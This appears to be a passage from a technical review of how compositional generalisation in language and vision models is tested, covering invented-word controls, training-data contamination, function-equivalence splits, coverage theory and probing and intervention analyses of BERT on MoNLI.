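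Another of their arguments doesn't depend on any estimate of exposure. A model that applied a rule to "X saw Y" should do about equally well whatever word replaces X. T5 learned the relevant training examples perfectly in every version, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 83% depending on how the word was represented, which is good evidence that it did not treat words as interchangeable symbols.

Later work with new embeddings chooses the vectors more carefully. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an", describes made-up vectors that are typical of real words without being close to any particular one. In Llama 3.2, these vectors were on average 1.114 units from the centre of a group of real words, compared with 1.111 for the real words. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word in the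 vocabulary was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words. Nobody seems to have repeated the COGS experiment with vectors like these. Doing so would help to show how much of T5's failure came from odd vectors.

The number of examples may also matter. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training new embeddings to stand for a style of answer. Embeddings trained with several sentence patterns, some containing "not", worked more reliably than those trained with only one, but they were also trained for about ten times as many steps.

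### The same control in other tasks

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the string replacements to SCAN's "turn left" split and to two splits of GeoQuery. The pretrained models, T5 and BART, did much worse with invented strings, while the networks trained from scratch did not. This result makes sense because "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally meaningless to a network with no pretraining. The result also means that the invented strings are not hard in themselves.

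Replacing the words changed how the models ranked. Sun and colleagues measured the agreement between the rankings of six models on the original and changed data, where 1 means the same order. Agreement was between 0.54 and 0.69 for GeoQuery and below 0.3 for SCAN. Repeated runs on identical data gave 0.76 on average, so not all of the disagreement comes from the new words. One of the GeoQuery splits was an ordinary random split, where trouble with invented strings can't be a failure to generalise to held-out combinations.

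Fu and Frank (2024), in *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, applied the idea to sentence inference. Deciding whether "A man tries to catch his dog" entails "A man catches his pet" requires combining two inferences, that trying doesn't guarantee success and that a dog can be a pet. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on both kinds of inference and on some combinations of them, then tested it on other combinations. In a second version, they replaced the important words with made-up ones, so that "manage" became "blicke", "dog" became "ozf" and "pet" became "yqj". They kept the labels the same, and RoBERTa had to learn from the training examples how an ozf relates to a yqj.

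| | Real words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Both separate inferences correct | 92.9% | 81.4% |
| New combination correct | 46.2% | 39.3% |

Fu and Frank conclude that text seen in pretraining does not affect their results, because the training methods that did better with one vocabulary also did better with the other. The scores themselves did change, however. In the table, RoBERTa almost never got a combination of real words right without also getting both parts right. If the same holds for the invented words, then when RoBERTa got both parts right, it also got the combination right in about 46.2/92.9 ≈ 50% of cases with real words and 39.3/81.4 ≈ 48% with invented ones. This suggests that, as with T5 and the strings, nearly all of the loss came from the unfamiliar words and very little from combining them.

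### Sorting test items by what the model has seen

Researchers can also keep an existing test's words and sort its items by how much of each one occurs in the training data. Peng, Uselis and colleagues did this in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* for CLIP, a family of models that score how well a caption fits an image. CLIP models are known to be weak at binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which object. Given a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, they may score "a blue cube and a red ball" as highly as the correct caption.

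Peng and colleagues first made artificial data in which they knew every binding in the training set. They divided the test items into those whose bindings had all occurred in training, those with some new bindings, and those with only new bindings. Accuracy fell from each group to the next across nine versions of CLIP.

They then turned to real benchmarks, using the captions of COCO, a large collection of photographs, as a stand-in for the training data. In ARO VG-A, a model has to choose between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped. The correct captions shared bindings with COCO 79.8% of the time, and the swapped ones 41.8% of the time. A model could exploit this difference without looking at the image, by preferring whichever caption has a familiar binding and guessing when both or neither do. If each caption counts simply as familiar or not, the expected score is

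½ × (1 + 0.798 − 0.418) = 69%,

where guessing gives 50%. A word-pair table has the same advantage on a random split.

Only 1.2% of the items had no binding in common with COCO. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for items whose bindings all appear in COCO and items whose bindings never do, because the correct caption then can't benefit from being more familiar. Separating the scores this way changed the order of the leaderboard. Scores also dropped from seen to unseen bindings in two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, but less clearly.

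COCO is a reasonable stand-in for the data used to improve CLIP, though not for its much larger pretraining set. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that the four best models in its comparison had all been fine-tuned on COCO and averaged 56% to 58%, against 52% for the original CLIP. Several of the benchmarks take their images from COCO or a related collection, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better binding. A binding that is absent from COCO may still have occurred in pretraining, so Peng and colleagues' "unseen" group may contain some familiar items. *CREPE* (2023) instead compares items with the pretraining data itself, using three public collections, and sorts them into familiar combinations, new combinations and new words.

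These results do not show that such models are incapable of binding. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes models of the same general design, trained from scratch on artificial scenes. The training scenes contained between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the others. Models trained on few of the objects did little better than if they had ignored which property went with which object, while those trained on a large share were almost perfect.

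### Models with closed training data

Most leading language models are harder to check, because their developers don't publish the training data. Outsiders also can't add a new embedding to a model whose weights they don't have. Instead, they can study a model with open training data, write tests about events after training, or use invented words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems that match benchmark questions in content but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. Standard filters, which look for repeated wording, each removed at most 6.5% of the matches.

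They also fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half of the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. The models saw no versions of the other half. At a realistic rate of four rewritten versions per question in 10,000 training examples, accuracy on that unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than when the training data contained no rewritten questions. Similar questions from the same benchmark can therefore raise accuracy even when the test questions themselves are kept out of the training data.

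The search took about two days on eight high-end processors and covered 260 gigabytes of text, including only 1% of the pretraining data. The language model that judged the matches also missed some, including 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training text covered a test problem as part of a larger one. The search would be harder for a disjoint-substitution split, because a researcher would need to know whether "hedgehog" occurs as an object, or under "not" in a sentence that also mentions animals, which is harder than finding the word. The results apply only to Olmo 3, though Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to have at least as many matches.

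Using text written after a model was trained avoids the need to search its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) uses 111 passages that are too recent to have been in the training data of GPT-Neo, a model from 2021. Such a test stops working once developers train a model on later text, so someone has to keep writing new questions. Dates are also much better at ruling out memorised facts than memorised uses of words, because new facts are mostly described in old words. A news report from last week may describe an event that is in no model's training data, but its nouns have all appeared in the scope of "not" many times before.

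Invented words can be used to test any model, and they stay usable unless the test gets into training data. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them in all its experiments for this reason, and states that memorisation can't account for a model's performance on them. Invented words do rule out memorised answers, but a model can still draw on memorised examples of similar words. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes a test in which GPT-J had to turn 200 made-up adjectives into nouns ending in "-ness" or "-ity". GPT-J relied heavily on analogies with stored words, more than on a general rule.

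Invented words may also hint at their meaning. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that a pretrained model may infer a word's grammatical category from its form. The rest of the sentence can reveal even more. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that language models can translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Swapping the nouns in a well-known benchmark may therefore not hide the original sentences.

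Another drawback is that the model has to learn the new words, and it may fail at that before it has anything to combine. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models short descriptions of where things are relative to each other, such as A being to the left of B. In one version, they replaced the directions with nonsense words and included five examples in the prompt that showed nonsense descriptions next to their English equivalents.

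| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| Two steps | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |

Most of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy had already occurred at one step, where there is nothing to compose, although McPheat and colleagues interpret its collapse at two steps as a failure to understand and compose systematically. If GPT-4o understands a direction word 37% of the time, it will understand two in a row about 0.37² ≈ 14% of the time. That is also close to the one in eight expected from guessing among eight directions, so we can learn almost nothing about composition from the two-step score. When nonsense words replaced only the names of the things, both models did about as well as before. They could handle strange strings but had trouble working out their meanings from a few examples.

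A test with invented words therefore needs a control like the extra set for COGS, in which the new words appear without the difficult combination. *SynthWorlds* provides another kind of control by pairing two collections of documents with the same structure, one with real names and the other with invented ones. The difference between the scores shows how much a model gains from what it learned in pretraining. Making such material takes work. Khouja, Yang and colleagues needed experts to design new spellings for the Linguistics Olympiad puzzles in *LINGOLY-TOO*, so that the words looked unfamiliar but the puzzles could still be solved.

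If MoNLI replaced "dog" and "pug" with invented nouns, the test would have to state how they are related, since no model could already know. *DERELAB* (2026) does something similar for a different kind of reasoning, using prompts that describe hierarchies of invented categories. For MoNLI, a prompt could state that every ozf is a yqj and then ask whether "She does not own a yqj" entails "She does not own an ozf". The same questions without "not" would serve as the control, because they show whether the model has learned the relation between the nouns before it has to reverse it.

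## Splitting by what an input computes instead of the words it contains

A test item can combine familiar parts in a new way and still have the same solution as a training item. For example, sorting a list of numbers and then taking the largest gives the same answer as taking the largest without sorting. A model that has learned one of these procedures can get the other right without combining anything. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that overlaps of this kind account for much of the apparent ability of Transformers to combine operations. To remove the overlaps, they split their data by the function each item computes.

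### Different steps, same result

In each item, the model receives a sequence of operations and one or two six-letter strings, and has to output the result. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if several tie. Of three more operations, one moves every letter one place along the alphabet, one joins two strings, and one merges two strings while dropping repeats.

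Sort, filter and mode in two different orders can give the same output or different ones:

| String | filter, then mode, then sort | mode, then sort, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa, a, **a** | a, a, **a** |
| pepper | ee, e, **e** | p, p, **blank** |

The outputs match for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences F and F′ composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. A sequence and all its equivalents make up an equivalence class. The shared-equivalence score of a split is

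δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in the training set) / (all test sequences).

If δ is 0, every test sequence computes a function that no training sequence computes. If δ is 1, the test sequences are new, but all the functions they compute appear in training. Ensuring that no sequence appears in both training and test does not control δ.

Researchers who train networks to write programs faced the same problem earlier. *DeepCoder* (2016) describes a network that predicts which functions a program uses from the program's inputs and outputs. Each of its 500 test programs behaved differently from every training program on at least one input. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) goes further and keeps only the shortest program that computes each function, so no two programs in the data compute the same one. Comparing the text of programs would not be enough, because a model can reproduce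 a training program's logic in different code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) treats this as a form of memorisation.

### Building the split

Pruthi and colleagues build their split as follows:

1. Run every sequence on the same 1,000 random inputs.
2. For each pair of sequences, find the share of inputs on which the outputs match.
3. Link the two sequences if that share is above a threshold, which is 1% in the main experiment.
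4. Treat each connected group of sequences as one class.
5. Put each class wholly in the training set or wholly in the test set, with about half of the sequences on each side.

They raise δ by swapping roughly half the members of a test class for members of a training class, which keeps the test set the same size.

The method has the same outline as the disjoint-substitution split but holds out something else:

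| | Disjoint substitution (MoNLI) | Disjoint equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers group | nouns, by family | sequences of operations, by their outputs |
| What stays on one side | a family such as "dog" and its breeds | all sequences that compute much the same function |
| What both sides share | the operation, reversing entailment | the individual operations |
| What is new at test | the nouns | the overall function |
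| Shortcut it blocks | a table of word pairs and labels | treating a new sequence as a familiar function |

In the MoNLI split that Geiger and colleagues used, every fine-tuning and test example requires a model to find the relation between the nouns and then reverse it, so δ is 1 by this measure. The split can still test whether the reversal extends to new nouns, but a high score is not evidence that the model could combine its operations in a new way.

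A class-disjoint version of MoNLI would be hard to build because there are only two classes to split. An odd number of negations reverses entailment and an even number leaves it unchanged, so one side would have only odd numbers of negations and the other only even numbers. A model trained on the odd side could fit it perfectly by always reversing the relation, so the training data would not determine the right answers for the even side.

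### Scores with and without shared functions

The main experiments compare two kinds of small Transformer, both trained from scratch. Direct models learn only from final outputs, while step-by-step models also learn to write the result of each operation. Pruthi and colleagues first used random splits, with 80% of the sequences in training. On new sequences, direct models scored between 70% and 100% in some conditions and 0% in others.

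Direct models did best when the sequences included an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged. "Shift, identity, sort" computes the same function as "identity, shift, sort", so a random split almost always leaves an equivalent of each test sequence in the training set. Without the identity, the models still did fairly well on sequences of four to six string operations. Many of these operations overlap in the way that sort, filter and mode do.

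The zero scores came from a second set of operations, each a random lookup table that replaces every letter with a different one and gives no two letters the same replacement. Different sequences of these tables almost never compute the same function. Direct models got none of the new sequences right at any length from two to six operations, and a larger, 12-layer Transformer did no better.

The two-table case is the most surprising, because the training data usually contain enough information to work out the answer. Suppose "A then B" is held out, while "A then D", "C then D" and "C then B" are in the training set. The result of "A then B" for a letter x can be found in three steps:

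1. Look up what "A then D" makes of x, and call it y.
2. Find the letter w that "C then D" also turns into y. D never gives two letters the same replacement, so A must turn x into the same letter that C turns w into.
3. Look up what "C then B" makes of w. That is the answer.

Six tables of 26 letters have 156 entries, while storing the 24 training pairs separately takes 624. The direct models got the training pairs right without finding the shorter six-table solution.

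For the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues used the class-disjoint split. The 720 sequences each contained all six operations in a different order. With no classes shared, accuracy was 0.04, and with all classes shared it was 0.70. They then repeated the experiment with stricter definitions of equivalence, which make for a looser separation of training and test:

| Outputs must match on more than | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
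|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the supposedly disjoint split gives 0.84 because two sequences that match on 90% of inputs count as unrelated, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. *DeepCoder*'s criterion is even looser, because it treats two programs as different if a single output differs. Its network only guided a search for the right program, so the effect could be different there.

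A threshold of 1% has the opposite weakness, because it can link unrelated sequences. Two unrelated sequences that each output a single letter will match by chance on about one input in 26, or 4%, if all letters are equally likely. Classes are built from chains of links, so two members of the same class may never match at all. In the classes that Pruthi and colleagues describe, most sequences also share their last two steps. Holding out a whole class may therefore hold out a form of answer or a pair of operations as well as a function, which could explain some of the drop to 0.04. The lookup tables avoid this problem because their zeros come from random splits.

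Sharing classes raised accuracy less than one might expect until most of them were shared. In another set of runs, accuracy was 0.4% with no classes shared, 10% with half shared, 45% with 70% shared and 78% with all shared. If a model got 78% of the shared sequences right and none of the others, sharing half would give 39%, not 10%. Pruthi and colleagues found that small classes did worse even when shared. In the experiments with an identity operation, a model needed four or five of the seven members of a class in training before it got the rest right.

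They regard success through shared equivalence as largely an artifact of the benchmark. That seems too harsh for the identity operation. A lookup table would fail on a sequence it hadn't stored, so the model must have learned that the identity has no effect even in a new position. This is a modest kind of systematicity, much less than working out a new function from its parts.

### Step-by-step models and module coverage

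Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on every random split in which training and test sequences had the same number of operations, including those with lookup tables. Like the memorising learner that Geiger and colleagues used in 2019 to define fairness, these models had access to the value at each step, so they could learn each table separately and apply the tables one at a time.

Models that wrote out the steps still took some shortcuts. On the string operations, they sometimes gave the right final output after wrong intermediate ones. But on the lookup tables without an identity, which have no equivalences, the final answer was right exactly as often as the complete working was. So checking only final answers can overstate how often a model carries out the steps it writes.

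These models also did badly when the number of operations at test was far from the number in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mostly to module coverage, which is how well the training set covers each operation (or module) in the positions and next to the neighbours it will have at test. For positions, they measure the mismatch as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(test operations at position j ‖ training operations at position j),

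where k is the length of the sequence. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two distributions are the same and becomes large if something common at test was rare in training. A second measure applies the same idea to neighbouring pairs. CFQ's compound divergence also measures unfamiliar combinations, but neither it nor these two measures checks whether different combinations compute the same function.

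To vary coverage, the researchers made some operations more likely at a given position in training and the others more likely there at test. At the strongest setting, an operation was 220 times as likely as the alternatives to be chosen for a position in one of the two sets, and the odds were reversed in the other. Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Strong bias also reduced the number of different sequences from 360 to 50, so the researchers ran controls with equally few sequences but no bias. Coverage still affected accuracy, although the effect for string operations was smaller than it had first appeared.

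A training set can have good coverage without including every combination. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), a robot's control policy trained on 16 of 64 tasks, chosen so that every pair of instruction factors occurred together. It succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at new tasks, compared with 78.6% overall when trained on all 64.

The number of two-step training examples matters too. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), the share of two-step test tasks that the language model Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0% with no such examples to 33.6% with 250. The share also varied with the outer operation, and in one set of results it was 69% for one operation and zero for two others.

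### Llama 3 8B and LiveCodeBench

Pruthi and colleagues also tested the idea on real programs with Llama 3 8B, a pretrained 8-billion-parameter language model. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming websites, often with several solutions to each. Solutions to the same problem compute the same function, even if they use different methods or libraries, so they form a ready-made equivalence class. The model had to predict a program's output for a given input.

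The researchers picked nine functions with six solutions each. They made three fine-tuning sets with the same number of examples, which included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the functions. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the fine-tuning set included other solutions for the same function, but only slightly when it did not. Replacing function names with random strings did not change this, so the model wasn't only connecting names with answers.

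For a few functions, such as minLength, accuracy improved even without other solutions in training. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that similar functions with different names had remained in the data. They also note that they could not control coverage, length, order or structure with real programs, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. Solutions to the same problem tend to resemble each other in other ways, such as the type of answer they return.

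Pruthi and colleagues also assume that pretraining had not included the output-prediction task, and they support this with the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. That accuracy is reasonable evidence about the task but weaker evidence about the functions, because the model may have been trained on online solutions to these problems without learning to predict their outputs. The study also covers only nine functions and one model from 2024, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about current systems.

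### Models that can only add

A mathematical result helps to explain how a network can fit every training combination and fail on new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse kernel models, which judge a new input by its similarity to the training inputs and which approximate neural networks under some conditions. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they have in common. For inputs with two components, they prove that the output has the form

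- f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b) for a pair from the training set;
- f₁(a) + f₂(b) for a new pair.

The extra term lets the model memorise any training set, but it is missing for new pairs. For those, the model has only the same kind of sum that prevented the linear classifiers of 2015 from accepting (dog, animal) and (banana, fruit) while rejecting (dog, fruit) and (banana, animal). When inputs have more than two components, the model can also use values for partial combinations that occurred in training.

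Such a model therefore can't solve some simple tasks. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model must decide whether two items belong together. If the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new, a model that accepts the first two must also wrongly accept at least one of the last two. It can't infer that A goes with C from knowing that A goes with B and B goes with C.

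Reversal under negation isn't a sum either, since the effect of "not" depends on the relation between the nouns. MoNLI largely avoids this difficulty because its fine-tuning data includes both directions of entailment with "not". A model that already represents the relation between "dog" and "pug" will therefore have had to combine that kind of relation with negation during fine-tuning, before the test.

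Even where a sum would solve the task, Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways for training to go wrong. They call one of them a memorisation leak: the model stores part of each training answer in f₁₂, so it has too little left for new pairs. In a task of adding two hidden numbers, it predicts m times the right answer, with

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that appear in training paired with every other value, and S, at most ½, is the weight that the representation gives to each single component. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model outputs 4 when the correct answer is 6. Increasing p to 4 raises m to 8/9.

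The other failure is a shortcut bias. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the category. The hardest split removed so many combinations that the context alone predicted two thirds of the training labels but gave the wrong label for every test item. Kernel models got either all or none of the test items right, depending on details of the network. Three kinds of deep image network scored worse than chance on the same split. These networks also produced sums that were too small in the addition task, as the formula predicts. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, and they note that other ways of learning could avoid these limits.

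### Coverage and scale

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask how far a learner can get by exchanging parts that behave alike. Their simplest task has the form

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

Two choices of (x₁, x₂) are functionally k-equivalent if, in the training data, they give matching answers for at least k values of x₃ and never give different answers for the same x₃. An input is within k-coverage if a series of swaps between equivalent choices turns it into a training input. By the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on these swaps can't be expected to succeed on inputs outside k-coverage.

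The three-step solution for the lookup tables is an exchange of this kind, replacing "A applied to x" with "C applied to w" because both gave the same result when followed by D. Pruthi and colleagues present their concept as distinct from Chang's because theirs compares whole functions rather than parts of the input, but the two concepts overlap in this example. Many of the held-out table pairs are within coverage, yet direct models scored zero.

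Weak evidence may be part of the reason. With only six tables, at most three others can confirm any one exchange, and Chang and colleagues found that GPT-2 models learned weakly supported inputs late, if at all. Pruthi and colleagues also held out each pair of tables for every letter, whereas Chang and colleagues held out individual inputs.

Chang and colleagues prove that, for n possible symbols, a learner of this kind needs a number of training examples that grows roughly as n raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k. In experiments, the power was 2.26, which corresponds to a k of about 2. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the data needed by nearly five. The power stayed about the same for models with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so using a bigger model did not make up for having less data. Writing out the intermediate results lowered the power from 2.58 to 1.76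 for a three-step task.

It helped less when x₂ also fed directly into the second step. Two choices of (x₁, x₂) with the same intermediate result can then give different final answers, so the learner can't treat them as interchangeable. Chang and colleagues also argue that pure pattern matching can't extend negation to statements outside the observed data. On that view, a model couldn't learn to handle MoNLI's held-out nouns from the fine-tuning data alone, and the two models without pretraining did fail. Pretrained models have another way to handle these nouns, because their word vectors place an unseen noun near familiar ones.

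*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Each task uses a small network made by adding together a few sets of weights, called modules. A larger, standard network receives a description of the task and an input, and must predict the small network's output. With 16 modules in combinations of up to three, the larger network's predictions explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. Larger networks did better, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

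By definition, no two of these tasks are the same function, and the large network never sees intermediate results, so composition equivalence can't explain its success. The conclusion that direct models can't handle new functions is therefore too broad. Pruthi and colleagues' results support that conclusion for short chains of operations with few examples of each. Adding modules together may be easier than applying them one after another, and Redhardt and colleagues had many more tasks to train on.

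Their results depend on the choice of training tasks. Every module has to appear in training, and no group of modules may be combined only with each other. Otherwise, different sets of modules can fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on the test. Scores fell when some modules were rare in training, but not when some were very common. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network whose size grows only in proportion to the number of modules can approximate all the tasks, though they do not prove that training will find this solution. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) likewise found that generalisation on images depended on the variety of the training data rather than its quantity.

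### Asking for the rule instead of splitting the data

If a model's pretraining data is undisclosed, nobody can be sure that a combination or a function is new to the model. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) therefore use no train-test split. They show a language model every example in a small dataset and ask it for a program that generates them all.

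Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each place, and each output is a grid of 16 cells. Every letter controls four cells. That makes 16 possible inputs. A program that uses this structure needs eight entries, one for each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. Counting letters and cells, its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that just lists the examples has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Xu and colleagues convert each program into a table, take its size L, add 20 for every wrong output, and compute

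score = 100 × (320 − L) / 280,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled one row, in order. Its average fell to 73.2 when the rows were shuffled, and to 0.7 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. The complete data was enough to determine the rule in every case, so the models depended heavily on a convenient layout. GPT-4o scored zero in every layout. These models are well behind current ones, so their scores matter less than the comparison between layouts.

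The method reveals a memorised list, which a test score can't do. But it provides no direct evidence about new inputs, because the model has already seen every input. Xu and colleagues therefore showed four models only 8 of the 16 examples and asked for the outputs of unseen inputs. They found no significant correlation between accuracy on these inputs and the score for the rule. With one letter for each 2 × 2 block, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 86.7% of the new outputs right but scored only 1.9 for its program.

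Writing a program also requires a separate skill. Xu and colleagues tested this skill by giving the four models the rule in English. At least 98% of the resulting programs were correct, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain the low scores here, though it might on a harder task. They convert programs into tables using hand-made guidelines that may not fit other tasks, and they have no reliable way to score a rule stated in ordinary language. On MoNLI, a model could also recite from a linguistics textbook that negation reverses entailment, whether or not it uses that rule to label sentences.

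## What a pass shows about the model's internal computation

Neither a model's test score nor its correct statement of the rule shows what procedure it follows when it labels a sentence. Geiger and colleagues see "no formal relationship" between passing such a test and having a systematic internal structure, so they also examined BERT's internal vectors.

The word scorer only compares how general two nouns are, but it can give the same answers throughout MoNLI as a program that works out how the nouns are related. No split of the dataset can therefore distinguish the two. A proof that the training data are fair shows only that a learner with the right structure can pass, and a learner with a different structure may pass too.

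### INFER and the probes

Before looking for a structure inside BERT, Geiger and colleagues specified one, a short procedure that solves MoNLI, which they named INFER. INFER has one intermediate variable, lexrel, which stores the relation between the two nouns. Lexrel is "forward" if the premise noun is the more specific one and "reverse" if it is the more general one. INFER then checks for "not" and returns the opposite of lexrel if "not" is present, or lexrel itself if it is absent. An output of "forward" means entailment and "reverse" means neutral. If BERT works like INFER, some vector inside it should hold the value of lexrel, and the later layers should use that value to produce the answer. Probes test whether a vector holds the value, and interventions test whether the later layers use it.

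BERT gives each word of its input a vector and recomputes the vectors in each of its 12 layers. Geiger and colleagues examined the BERT model they had fine-tuned on negated examples at three positions in each layer, or 36 locations in total. The positions were the premise noun, the hypothesis noun, and a marker at the start of the input, whose last-layer vector BERT uses for its answer.

At each location they trained one probe to predict lexrel and another to predict INFER's final output. The probes were linear classifiers with four hidden units. Because a probe can memorise labels, they also trained probes on a control task with random labels. They then measured selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels and 55% on the random ones has a selectivity of 40 points. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the control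 task, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points.

Selectivity for lexrel was high at every location except the opening marker in layers 1 and 2 (34 of 36). Selectivity for the final output was high at every location except the marker in layers 1 to 4 (32 of 36). In layers 3 and 4, the marker's vector therefore seems to carry the relation but not yet the answer, which matches the order in which INFER computes them.

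That is suggestive, but a probe shows only that a vector correlates with a value, not that BERT uses the value. For example, the vector for "dogs" surely also encodes that the noun is plural, and a probe could detect this even though grammatical number doesn't affect any label in MoNLI.

The probes also lacked the behavioural test's safeguard of disjoint nouns. Geiger and colleagues trained and evaluated them on all of MoNLI, so they scored each probe only on nouns it had seen in training. The control task penalises a probe that memorises separate examples, but it may not penalise one that memorises nouns. "Pug" and "dog" stand in the same relation in every sentence, so memorising them helps a probe predict the real labels, but not the control labels if each example has its own random label. High selectivity could therefore mean that the vectors encode a general relation, or only that they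 let the probe recognise the nouns.

Testing on new nouns would help decide between these explanations. The doubt is serious for BERT, since Ravichander and colleagues' hypernym probe failed on pairs of unfamiliar words.

### Swapping vectors between pugs and elms

An interchange intervention tests whether BERT uses what a vector contains. It runs the model on two examples, copies the vector at one location from the second run into the first, and lets the remaining layers finish. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a negated sentence about trees and elms and a vector from an example about pugs and dogs:

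| | Premise noun | Hypothesis noun | lexrel | INFER's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, with "not" | trees | elms | reverse | entailment |
| Second example, which supplies the vector | pugs | dogs | forward | – |
| First example with the second's lexrel | trees | elms | forward | neutral |

Not holding trees entails not holding elms, so the first answer is "entailment". Setting lexrel to "forward" makes INFER return "neutral" instead. If the chosen location in BERT holds the relation, and the later layers use it, the copied vector should also change BERT's answer to "neutral". If the answer stays at "entailment", the information that determines it must be somewhere else.

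This pair crosses the behavioural split, because "tree" is one of the fine-tuning families and "dog" is held out. The paper doesn't report results for such swaps separately, though doing so would have connected the two tests.

In general, the answer should flip if the two examples have different relations and stay the same if they have the same one. A vector that BERT ignores will pass half of these tests, since copying it never changes the answer. It would pass all of them on a set of 1,339 examples that share one relation. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked only for sets of examples that contain both relations.

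Testing every pair of examples takes 2,678 × 2,678 swaps, or about 7 million, at each location. Doing this at all 36 locations would have taken too much computation, so the researchers tried a random sample of swaps at each one and picked the most promising, the hypothesis noun in layer 3. After running all 7 million swaps there, they searched for groups in which every swap between two members had the effect that INFER predicts. Finding the largest such group is computationally intractable, so they used a greedy search that discards the worst-fitting examples one by one, which found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

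On each of these groups, the vector at one location has the same role as lexrel in INFER. This is what they mean by writing that BERT "partially embeds" a theory of lexical entailment and negation. The claim doesn't cover the rest of MoNLI, where BERT might use other locations, only part of the vector, or a different procedure.

A group of 98 can be strong evidence. It involves about 9,500 swaps between different examples, all of which succeeded. If each pair had an even chance of fitting, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. The group isn't random either, since its examples contain only 13 of the 69 hyponyms in MoNLI and form a coherent area of meaning.

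The same facts also support a weaker interpretation. The 98 examples are 3.7% of the dataset, and all four groups together are 9%. Geiger and colleagues searched for the groups in the same data they report, at a location they had chosen because it looked promising. A coin toss is an easy baseline to beat, because a network that treats similar nouns alike will produce large groups for reasons unrelated to INFER. A theory of negation that holds for 13 hyponyms is closer to a set of local patterns than to a general rule.

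The size of the largest group is a poor guide to how often INFER is right, because a single failed swap is enough to exclude an example. If 92% of all pairs fitted INFER and the failures were scattered at random, the expected size of the largest group would be about 98. A group of that size could also occur with a far lower overall share if the successes were concentrated in a few families of nouns. The share of the 7 million swaps that came out as predicted would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

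Copying a whole vector also transfers information other than the relation. In layer 3, the vector at the hypothesis noun probably still encodes which noun it is, so the swap above may amount to replacing "elms" with "dogs". If BERT used the shortcut of classifying by the hypothesis noun alone, the swap would still change its answer from "entailment" to "neutral", as INFER predicts, because "dogs" is a category word.

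### Causal abstraction and alignment search

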